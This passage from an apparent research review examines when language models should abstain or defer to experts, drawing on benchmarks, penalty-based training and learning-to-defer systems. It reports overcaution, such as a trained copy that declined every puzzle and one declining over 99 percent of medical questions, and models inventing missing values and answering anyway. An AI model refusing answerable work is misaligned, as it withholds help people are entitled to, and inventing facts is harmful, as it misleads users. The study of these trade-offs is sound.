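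A more recent study, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared 15 models with only one person on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions were of four kinds: physical scenarios, precise calculations, individual words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models and the human volunteer gave a probability with each answer. The volunteer had internet access and exactly one minute per question.

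The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, just behind the two best models. But Brier scores also reward accuracy, so they don't show on their own whose confidence ratings were more informative. For comparison, the table also gives the Brier score that each would have got by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, as the botanist did.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | Reduction |
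|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | none; 48% worse |

By this measure, the volunteer's ratings added the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus 4.6's Brier score mainly by getting more questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings added nothing overall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were misleading because it was so overconfident.

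The result is anecdotal because it comes from one volunteer, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The volunteer's scores on the four equally large categories were 88, 92, 56 and 28 percent, which average 66 percent instead of the reported 70.5. Much of the improvement was also easy to achieve, because giving each category one suitable confidence figure would have produced more than half of it. A calculation, for example, is obviously easier to answer than the color of a distant kiosk. None of the questions required specialist training, so the test provides little evidence about experts.

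An earlier web page for the benchmark, ConfidenceBench's *Confidence Bench*, used a different scoring system that ran from −10,000 to 1,000. Its single human tester scored 397, while the best of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. The page concluded that humans were "still decisively better". In the later paper, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that two models had lower (better) Brier scores than their human tester and suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline. One tester is too few to support either conclusion about people in general.

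The newest models in these comparisons with people are Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both have successors. The experts' advantage on *SciPredict* could already have disappeared, since leading models now differ widely in how readily they decline, with guessing rates from 4 to 59 percent on AA-Omniscience in late 2026. A newer model would surpass the experts in discrimination if its ratings reached an AUROC above 0.83. To test this, researchers would need questions from newer experiments and a new panel of scientists to rate them, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the papers that answer the existing 405 questions.

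## Questions that experts say cannot be answered

In the cases discussed so far, an expert's "I don't know" is weak evidence about what a model should do, because experts and models know different things. That difference doesn't matter when a question omits information that anyone would need to answer it. If a question asks what dose to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, nobody can work out the dose, so a model should decline to answer if a competent vet does. If experts can reliably recognize such questions, their judgment could serve as a standard for when models should abstain.

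A question can lack an answer for several reasons, and each takes a different kind of knowledge to notice.

| Problem | Example | What someone must know to notice it | What would make the question answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The dose for a dog of unknown weight | Which facts the answer depends on | The missing fact |
| False premise | The rotamer of the histidine at position 63 of mSandy2 (which is a leucine) | The true facts | Correcting the question |
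| Open question | Whether an unproved conjecture is true | What researchers have and haven't established | New research |

Most pet owners could tell that the dog's weight matters, but only someone who knows the protein would object to "histidine", and only someone who follows the research can say whether a question is still open. An open question can also become answerable next year with the same wording.

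### How AbstentionBench labels its questions

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench mainly from existing datasets. They listed 82 and kept those in which at least some questions called for abstaining. The final 20 include three that they made by altering well-known datasets. Each question has a yes-or-no label for whether a model should abstain.

Many of these labels come from the original datasets. Others come from simple rules:

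- For MediQ, a set of medical questions, the researchers deleted everything about the patient and left only the question.
- For GPQA, a program looked for questions that began with background information and made a second copy without it.
- For FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs, they compared versions from October and December 2024. If the answer had changed in between, they labeled the question "should abstain".

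Rules like these can mislabel a question. A science question may still be answerable without its background, especially if the answer options give hints. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one set of web searches after finding that many made sense without the accompanying text.

The FreshQA labels also depend on which model is tested. A model trained before December 2024 couldn't have learned the new answer, but a model trained in 2026 could have, and an older model could find it with a search engine. Labels written for one generation of models would therefore be wrong for the next.

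AbstentionBench has no human baseline. Its makers labeled 300 model responses by hand to check their automatic judge, but they didn't have people answer the questions. The results therefore show how far models depart from the labels, but not whether experts would have done better.

The table compares two models with versions that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Right answers on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
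|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

The extra training raised the share of right answers by 3 to 5 percentage points and lowered abstention by 20 to 28 points. Llama 3.1 declined to answer 66 percent of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and 68 percent with 405 billion, so size made almost no difference. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

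The automatic judge missed about 17 percent of real abstentions, so even a model that always abstained when it should would have scored only about 83 percent. Qwen2.5 scored 71 percent, which is only about 12 points below that limit.

Models did best on questions with unknown answers, such as those about future events and unsolved problems, and were nearly perfect on one set of these. They hardly ever abstained on MediQ. One likely reason is that models can learn from their training text that a famous problem is unsolved, but must infer that a particular exam question is missing information about the patient.

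### Removing a clinical fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made subtler changes to medical exam questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*. To build their test, MedAbstain, they had GPT-4.1-mini list the key facts in each question, pick the one whose absence would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrite the question without it. They gave the tested models each altered question both with and without an option to abstain.

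Annotators judged whether a clinician could still answer a sample of the altered questions with high confidence or would defer, ask for more information or order tests. They thought abstaining was right for 38 of 49 questions (78 percent), though with so few questions the true share could be anywhere from 64 to 87 percent. In the other 11, the AI had apparently removed a fact that a clinician could do without. A benchmark that labeled all 49 "should abstain" would mark an ideal clinician wrong on about a fifth of them.

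Machcha and colleagues don't give the annotators' qualifications, so it is hard to know how much weight these judgments deserve. By the annotators' standard, the Qwen models in this check did badly. They abstained on only 7 of the 49 questions, including 5 of the 38 they should have declined.

GPT-4.1's results suggest that the right label also depends on the stakes. On complete questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, it chose the correct option 82 percent of the time. With the key fact missing and an option to abstain, it never abstained, and it still chose the originally correct option 65 percent of the time. It may have seen some of these public questions in training. If the original answer still counts as right, its expected score per question is

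*0.65 − 0.35λ*

GPT-4.1's average score for answering every question is 0.30 points with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and −1.10 with a penalty of 5. It reaches zero at a penalty of about 1.9. With a penalty of 1, GPT-4.1 therefore did better by answering everything than by declining everything, so these questions are not unanswerable in the strict sense that nobody has any chance of being right. The missing fact makes answering too risky when a patient is involved, though perhaps not in an exam.

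The annotators were thinking of a clinic, where a doctor can order another test. The models were told, as in an exam, that exactly one option was correct and that they should make their best effort to select it, and doctors given the same instructions might well have guessed too.

### Removing the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", leaving the questions themselves unchanged. Each model gave an answer and a confidence rating.

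| | Right on the original questions | Chose "Insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 24% | 76% |

A model choosing at random among the four options would have abstained 25 percent of the time. GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models tested, abstained less often.

Part of the problem is that the new option is false, because the question still contains all the information it did before and only the correct answer is missing from the list. The wording matters, as it did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, and here it could make a knowledgeable test-taker abstain less often than an ignorant one.

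GPT-5 looks better than GPT-4o on confidence ratings, although GPT-4o looks more cautious by abstentions alone. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81 to 69 percent when the right answer was removed, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91 to 86. A developer who discarded every answer with a confidence of 80 percent or less would have kept 19 wrong answers per hundred questions from GPT-5 and 43 from GPT-4o.

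In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to unaltered questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' accuracy and confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But nothing had been removed from these questions, so a doctor would have been right to ignore the warning after reading one carefully. They didn't test any doctors, so we don't know how many would have done so.

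### What people without special training can recognize

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public whether questions could be answered. They recruited 126 people online and analyzed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24. Half of the pool was school mathematics problems, and the unanswerable ones lacked a quantity needed for the solution. The other half was common-sense questions from AbstentionBench, and the unanswerable ones had a false premise, an unclear meaning or no known answer.

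Participants first pressed a button marked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They then typed an answer or explained why there wasn't one. Pressing the right button earned points toward a bonus of up to 20 pence.

People recognized unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, but they were better at recognizing answerable ones, mainly because of the mathematics questions. They spent about the same time on both kinds. All the reasoning models compared (4 to 32 billion parameters) abstained less reliably than people did.

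The human and model results are only loosely comparable. The participants had seen examples of both kinds of question and had a definition of each on the screen. The models were also told that information might be missing, but they wrote free responses, which another model judged. The models were given 1,000 questions, while the participants were given 24, chosen partly because they sounded natural. None of the models was close to the best available in 2026.

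People and models also seem to fail differently. A person asked who the prime minister is may assume the question is about their own country. The models were more likely to make up a typical value for a missing number and carry on calculating. They often identified the gap but answered anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models expressed doubt as they worked and then gave a definite answer.

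The study had about 21 people answer each question, far more than most expert panels do, but its results don't apply to specialist questions. The participants knew how to do the sums, so they could see when a number was missing. Someone who doesn't know how doctors choose between two antibiotics can't tell whether a question should have mentioned the patient's kidney function.

Researchers also cannot assume that specialists would agree as readily as people do about everyday matters. The physicians who marked German flashcard answers differed widely in how often they abstained. Experts may also fill gaps with whatever is usual in their own practice. A doctor who isn't told a patient's weight may assume an average adult and give a dose, much as a participant might assume which country a question is about. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the person asking shares the assumption.

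### Errors in experts' answer keys

Experts who write questions also set the official answers, and they make mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using a version of PaperQA2 and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation.

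The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the exam, ran its own check and put the error rate at 18 percent.

Even careful question writers could produce an error rate this high. The makers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 90 percent of the other 95 right. If the makers keep only the questions on which the model's answer differs from the official one, they keep about 9.5 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, which raises the error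 rate from 5 to 34 percent.

Errors in the answer key are especially damaging to a test of abstention. If 30 percent of the key is wrong, someone who knows the literature perfectly can match it on only 70 percent of the questions. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, that person scores 40 out of 100 instead of 100. Their confidence ratings will also look far too high, although every answer was right. With any penalty above about 2.3, they would score more by abstaining on every question.

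When a question depends on interpretation, a careful chemist might refuse to give a single answer because two definitions lead to different results. The answer key lists only one, so the refusal earns no credit and looks like ignorance. Anyone who used such a test to measure how often experts should abstain would count some of the best abstentions as failures.

### Labels that expire

A correct "unanswerable" label becomes wrong if experts later solve the problem. AbstentionBench treats questions about unsolved problems as unanswerable, and until 1994 "Is Fermat's Last Theorem true?" would have been a good example. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded. If a test-maker had labeled the question "unanswerable" in 1990 and never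 updated the label, an evaluator would now count the right answer, "yes", as a failure to abstain.

How quickly such labels go out of date depends on the pace of research. Suppose a test labels 100 open problems "unanswerable". If mathematicians solve four of them in a year, 96 percent of the labels are still correct. If mathematicians and AI systems together solve 30 in six months, 30 percent of the labels are wrong.

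In 1990, mathematicians could correctly say that nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but they would have had no grounds for saying that nobody could find out. Claiming that a question can't be answered requires much stronger evidence, such as a proof that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle it. Such proofs exist for a few problems, including the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets.

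An open question may not call for abstention. Suppose a test in 1990 asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and gave one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of less than nine points for a wrong answer. A mathematician who was 90 percent sure of the theorem should have answered "yes". She would have been wrong to claim that she could prove it, but she didn't need a proof to answer.

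Models face a further difficulty because their training ends on a certain date. If somebody proves a conjecture after that date, a model asked about it might reply "I don't know" or "This is an open problem." The first reply is still honest, but the second is a false claim about the state of mathematics. Perhaps models did so well on AbstentionBench's unsolved problems partly because they had learned which problems are famously open, and that knowledge goes out of date without any sign.

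Test-makers could reduce the problem by recording the date of each label and the reason for it. From a label such as "No published proof as of June 2026", a later user would know what to check. A label on the dog question needs no date, since no discovery will reveal the weight of an unnamed dog.

### Questions that five experts failed to solve

Experts can also fail to answer a question whose answer is known. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test of 99 questions about real biological data. One type of question asks which gene researchers switched off in a set of cells, and another asks which virus infected a patient, given the genetic material in a sample. The answers come from records of the experiment or from a separate laboratory test, so they can be known even if nobody can work them out from the data. Each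 question writer also had to submit an analysis showing that the data contain the relevant signal.

Up to five specialists tried each question from scratch. For 76 questions, at least one specialist found the answer, and none solved the other 23. Anthropic says a question may go unsolved because it is faulty, because the data do not contain enough information, or because people lack the knowledge to find the answer. It had already removed four questions as faulty after further checks.

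If five specialists fail to answer a question, that is weak evidence that it cannot be answered. If one specialist in five could answer it, a panel of five would still fail 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If only one in ten could, the panel would fail 59 percent of the time.

AI models then solved some of the 23 questions. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, was right in 30 percent of its attempts. The experts scored zero because Anthropic selected questions that none of them had solved, and a new panel would probably solve a few. Even so, the results show that a question can be answerable even if a panel of experts couldn't answer it.

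At 30 percent accuracy, the model would lose points by answering all 23 questions if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 0.43. With a penalty of 1, it should decline unless it can tell which of its answers are right.

Repeated attempts are one way to tell whether a model can solve a question reliably. Every model tried each question five times. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 23.5 percent of its attempts on the 23 questions that experts had not solved, and the published percentages are consistent with it solving nine of them at least once. It solved four of those nine reliably, in at least four of five attempts, and another four only once or twice. On the questions that experts had solved, 86 percent of its successes were reliable.

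If Opus 4.6 had abstained wherever the experts failed, it would have lost the four questions it could solve reliably. Answering only when at least four attempts agreed would have kept those four and dropped the lucky successes. But a model can make the same mistake five times. Anthropic's figures don't include how often that happened, and a developer would need to know before using agreement to decide when a model should abstain.

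## Reference points other than the expert's abstention rate

Forced answering, which requires a model to answer the questions it declined, can show whether it declined the right ones. If those answers are correct more often than the abstention threshold requires, the model was too cautious. This method needs an answer key but doesn't require people to take the test for comparison.

### What the model would have said

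Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a version of this check on models they had trained to abstain. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its score. The usual reward works like plain accuracy, so it encourages guessing. Reinforced Hesitation instead deducts a penalty, λ, for a wrong answer and gives 0 for "I don't know". They trained a separate copy of the model for each of several values of λ.

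One set of copies, based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, worked on 2,538 hard competition mathematics problems. The copy trained without a penalty answered almost everything, getting 88.5 percent right and 11.4 percent wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined to answer 34 percent of the problems and got only 2.75 percent wrong.

A model can also reduce its errors by declining at random. To rule this out, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the no-penalty copy had done on the problems that each copy usually declined. On the 154 problems that the penalty-1 copy declined, the no-penalty copy was right 33.6 percent of the time. At that accuracy, answering them all would have given about 52 right answers and 102 wrong ones, so with a penalty of 1 it was better to decline them.

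| Penalty in training | Abstention threshold | Problems declined | No-penalty copy right on these | No-penalty copy right on those added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 33.6% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% | 77% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% | 87% |

The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that each copy declined everything the previous one did. Under the threshold rule, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 should make a model decline extra problems on which its chance of being right is between 83 and 91 percent. The actual chance was 87 percent. The increase from 2 to 5 also fits the rule, and the increase from 1 to 2 misses by about a percentage point. These are averages, though, and 87 percent could also come from mixing problems the model always solves with problems it usually gets wrong.

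The check needs a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty-10 copy declined 878 problems, giving up about 660 right answers to avoid 216 wrong ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer loses 10 points, but a very bad one if it loses only 1.

Once there is a penalty, the check can identify too much caution as well as too little. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every puzzle and scored 0. This was too cautious, because the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20. On medical exam questions, a penalty-10 copy declined more than 99 percent. That would look absurdly high beside any doctor's abstention rate, but the copy probably had very little to gain by answering more, because the threshold for answering was 91 percent and none of the medical copies was right more than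 87 percent of the time when it answered.

The main weakness of the check is that the no-penalty copy is a different model. The two copies started from the same point but then learned from different rewards, so one may be able to solve a problem that the other can't. Kalai and colleagues avoided this by telling GPT-5-mini itself to guess, although they had to compare separate runs. Even a guess made immediately after declining may understate what the model could do, because the model may have stopped working on the problem early. The check also covers only the questions a model declined. An evaluator needs confidence ratings or repeated attempts to find answers the model should have withheld.

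Experts provide the answer key here, and their own abstentions aren't used. They can also help with questions that have no key yet. In *SciPredict*, scientists' feasibility ratings predicted which of Claude Opus 4.5's answers would be right.

### A penalty set by the use

A hospital could also choose the penalty itself, and an evaluator could hold any model to the threshold that follows from it. This would apply the approach of the open-rubric tests to real consequences.

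Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a small model medical questions and stated the penalty for a wrong answer, before any penalty training. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 should have made the model abstain far more often, but its abstention rate went from 6.6 to 5.9 percent. Copies trained with those two penalties abstained on 46 and 93 percent of questions. On another set of medical questions, eleven leading models of the time never abstained, even with a stated penalty of 100. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so this problem may be becoming less common. A developer who needs a particular threshold should still measure whether the model's abstentions match it.

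#### Who would choose the number

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest, as an example, a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Developers are badly placed to choose better values because they seldom see what happens after a wrong answer. The hospital or school that uses the model does see, and usually has to answer for the harm. But it also wants to avoid lawsuits, so patients or students should have a say too. Regulators could set a minimum penalty for dangerous uses. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, regulators and professional bodies already expect descriptions of how a system defers in individual cases, but such descriptions don't establish how much a mistake should count.

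Few pharmacists could say whether a wrong dose is 5 or 8 times as bad as a right one is good. Choosing between track records is easier. The records below show results per 100 problems for four of the mathematics copies. A hospital would use records from its own kind of question.

| Record | Right | Wrong | Declined | Best choice if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | below 0.17 |
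| B | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 0.17 to 5.7 |
| C | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| D | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | above 7.6 |

Moving from C to D gives up 19 right answers to avoid about 2.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A pharmacist who prefers D has therefore set the penalty for a wrong answer above 7.6 without naming a figure. A second set of records with different gaps would narrow the range and show whether the pharmacist's choices are consistent. The exercise takes minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how many of the questions the pharmacist could have answered.

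A single penalty for a whole hospital would be crude because the stakes vary from case to case. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician read patients' messages and a model's replies without seeing the official answers. In one case, the model's recommendation matched the official answer, but the clinician thought it premature because the condition needed time to become apparent. In another, the clinician thought the reply put off a decision and objected that the patient needed urgent care. Sixteen cases are too few to compare abstention rates, but judgments like these could help a hospital sort its questions into groups with different penalties.

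Practitioners' knowledge of consequences is indispensable here, and researchers can collect it by asking them directly.

### Handing the question to a human

If a particular specialist will answer whenever the model declines, her chance of being right can go straight into the calculation.

Let *m* be the model's chance of being right on a question, *e* the expert's, and *k* the cost in points of asking her, which covers her time and the delay. With the usual scoring, the expected results are

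*model answers: m(1 + λ) − λ*

*expert answers: e(1 + λ) − λ − k*

The −λ cancels, so handing over is better than letting the model answer when

*e − k/(1 + λ) > m*

The model should hand a question to the expert when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the deduction for asking. Dividing *k* by 1 + λ converts that deduction from points into probability. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer and a deduction of 0.1 points for asking, the expert's chance of being right has to be more than 5 percentage points higher than the model's.

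This table applies the rule to a system and a biologist, using that penalty and cost and invented chances. It also allows for leaving a question unanswered, which scores 0.

| Question | System's chance | Biologist's chance | Score if the system answers | Score if the biologist answers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotamer in mSandy2 | 60% | 30% | +0.2 | −0.5 | system answers |
| Ruined cells | 70% | 95% | +0.4 | +0.8 | biologist answers |
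| Result of an unpredictable experiment | 30% | 45% | −0.4 | −0.2 | nobody answers |

The system is more confident about the ruined cells than about the rotamer, yet it should hand over the question about the cells and answer the one about the rotamer itself. No threshold on its own confidence could produce that result. The system and the biologist are both weak on the experiment, and although she is the better of the two, it is best to leave that question unanswered. If somebody has to answer, as when a patient needs treatment today, the question should go to her as long as the penalty for asking her is less than 0.3 points.

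The best choices earn 1.0 points in total. A system given only the biologist's average, about 57 percent, would treat her as equally good at every question. It would keep the first two questions, hand her the third, and earn 0.4. A system that copied her abstentions would also earn 0.4. With a penalty of 1, she should decline the rotamer and experiment questions, so the system would forgo the rotamer question and answer the question about the cells itself.

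Her average abstention rate is even less useful. A second biologist with a 95 percent chance of answering the rotamer question correctly and a 30 percent chance on the cell question would have the same average accuracy and abstention rate as the first, but the system should refer the rotamer question to her and answer the cell question itself. To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often experts are right on each question, or at least each recognizable type of question.

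### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) studies a model that can either make a prediction or pass the case to a human decision-maker. Earlier work in the tradition of Chow's rule penalized the model by a fixed amount for every pass. The paper instead sets the penalty to the human's actual error on that case, and calls the method "learning to defer". It proves that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the human does equally well on every example.

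They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If it passes whenever it is unsure, these cases all go to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should classify them itself, even when it is unsure. Their experiments used simulated human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system on an expert's recorded decisions. They added a "defer" output to those the model already has. Each training example comes with the right answer and the expert's answer. Training always pushes the model toward the right answer, and where the expert was right it also pushes the model toward deferring. They proved that the ideal result of this training is the rule above with no cost of asking, which is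 to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. They noted that a cost is easy to add. The training data contain the expert's answers, right and wrong, but no record of when the expert would have abstained.

#### CoDoC

The largest medical test of the idea is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It works alongside an existing AI system for reading scans without changing it. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the truth, for instance from a biopsy (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It uses these to find the scores at which clinicians have been more accurate than the AI, typically those in the middle, and sends new cases with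 those scores to a clinician. The health system chooses how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, which amounts to setting the penalty according to the use.

In British breast screening, two people normally read each scan, with a third opinion if needed. On records from 25,856 women, CoDoC cut false positives by 25 percent without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. In a related test where it deferred to a single reader, it also improved on every individual reader, including those whose decisions had not been in its training data, which is encouraging given how much experts differ.

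CoDoC is less precise than the three-question example because it uses only the AI's score, so it treats all cases with the same score alike. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved only three. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and deferring gained almost nothing even when the researchers fitted the deferral rule to the test cases. A hospital using one of those two systems would have learned from its radiologists' records that the system should not defer to them based on its score.

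All these results come from historical data, and nobody used CoDoC to treat patients. In practice, a radiologist who sees only the difficult scans might read them differently from one who sees all of them.

#### Whose doubt should trigger the handover

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared handovers in both directions between an AI and physicians checking chest X-rays for lung injury. Accuracy was 86.9 percent when the AI read each X-ray first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4 percent when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. The AI alone was 84.7 percent accurate, and physicians alone were 80.8 percent accurate. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but physicians' uncertainty was apparently no better than the AI's for deciding which cases to hand over.

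A system's deferral rate is also a poor guide to how well it defers. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both scored the same on a standard measure of diagnostic performance, but one sent 36 percent of patients to an expert and the other sent 69 percent.

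### Language models that defer

Recent work on language models often leaves out the expert's errors. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) had reasoning models pass to an expert the mathematics problems that drew their longest reasoning, since models tend to make more errors when they reason at length. Handing over 7.5 percent of the problems cut Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from about 3 percent to 1 percent. The same method did not help OpenAI's o3.

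Zellinger and Thomson assumed a human expert who is always right, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. Of every 100 problems, the model handed over 7.5 and would have got only about 1.9 of them wrong. It would therefore have been right on roughly three-quarters of the problems it handed over, and a human expert helps only by doing better than that on the same problems. A mathematician who solves 90 percent of the whole test but only 60 percent of these problems would lower overall accuracy from about 97 to 96 percent. Zellinger and Thomson call this danger "accuracy drag". They recommend choosing experts by their performance on the problems that are hard for the model, which an overall baseline doesn't measure.

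Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also assume perfect experts, but they account for the delay that each question handed over adds for those behind it in the queue. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an expert's review, the model should hand over any question it is less than 90 percent likely to get right. If a long queue raises the total penalty for another review to 4, the cut-off falls to 60 percent. The right deferral rate can therefore change with the length of the queue, even when the model and the experts stay the same.

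Saketos and colleagues' system starts with no record of the model's accuracy, and it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the question. If the model looks reliable after a few lucky answers, the system may stop checking it. They therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that more questions go to experts early on.

Current models differ widely on when to involve a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models partial information about 50 synthetic patients, in four stages. At each stage, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when it had all the available information, Qwen 3.8 asked for more half the time. The data include each patient's true diagnosis but no diagnoses by clinicians, so we can tell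 which of the models' diagnoses were wrong, but not which deferrals would have led to better ones.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports on 200 cases that medical experts and a language model each diagnosed. The experts were right on 162. The model agreed with 148 of those correct diagnoses and with 10 of the experts' 38 incorrect ones.

| | Model agreed | Model disagreed |
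|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 148 | 14 |
| Expert wrong | 10 | 28 |

Deferring to the expert would have corrected the model's answer in the 14 cases that only the expert got right, but not in the 10 where both made the same mistake. In the remaining 28 cases that the expert got wrong, the model may have been right or may have made a different mistake, so a perfect choice between the two would have produced between 162 and 190 correct diagnoses. Neither the experts' overall accuracy of 81 percent nor the number of cases they declined would show this breakdown.

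Choosing between the model's answer and the expert's can also waste what the expert knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which a model and an expert each have a different piece of the relevant information, and each is right half the time. The system is also right half the time, no matter how it divides the cases between them. Accuracy rises if the expert instead tells the model what she knows. A biologist with a 30 percent chance of answering the rotamer question correctly might still know which laboratory made mSandy2, and that could be enough for the system to find the paper.
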